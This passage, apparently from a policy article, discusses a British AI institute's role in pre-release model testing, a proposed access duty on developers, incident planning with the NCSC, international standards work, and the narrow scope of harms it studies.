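These jobs would be useful, but they would not replace testing before release. A body that first sees a model when everyone else does can warn defenders, but it cannot get a flaw fixed before customers start using the model. A narrow duty on developers to provide access before a British launch, enforced by a separate regulator, would protect pre-release testing with the least risk to the institute's relationships, though Britain would still need Washington's consent.

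### A wider role on the same risks

The autumn's changes bring the institute closer to the security system in some ways. It is planning with the NCSC for incidents involving AI agents, and the new money for testing comes in the same package as money for cyber defence. Its role has also widened to include work that is closer to diplomacy than to intelligence. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and wants it to help write international standards.

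The range of harms the institute studies has not widened in the same way. In his October speech, Narayan described dealing with new social harms as work for ministers, citing the ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent and a planned social media ban for under-16s. He gave the institute the job of understanding how advanced systems behave and helping to shape technical standards. Burnham's four principles do not mention bias.
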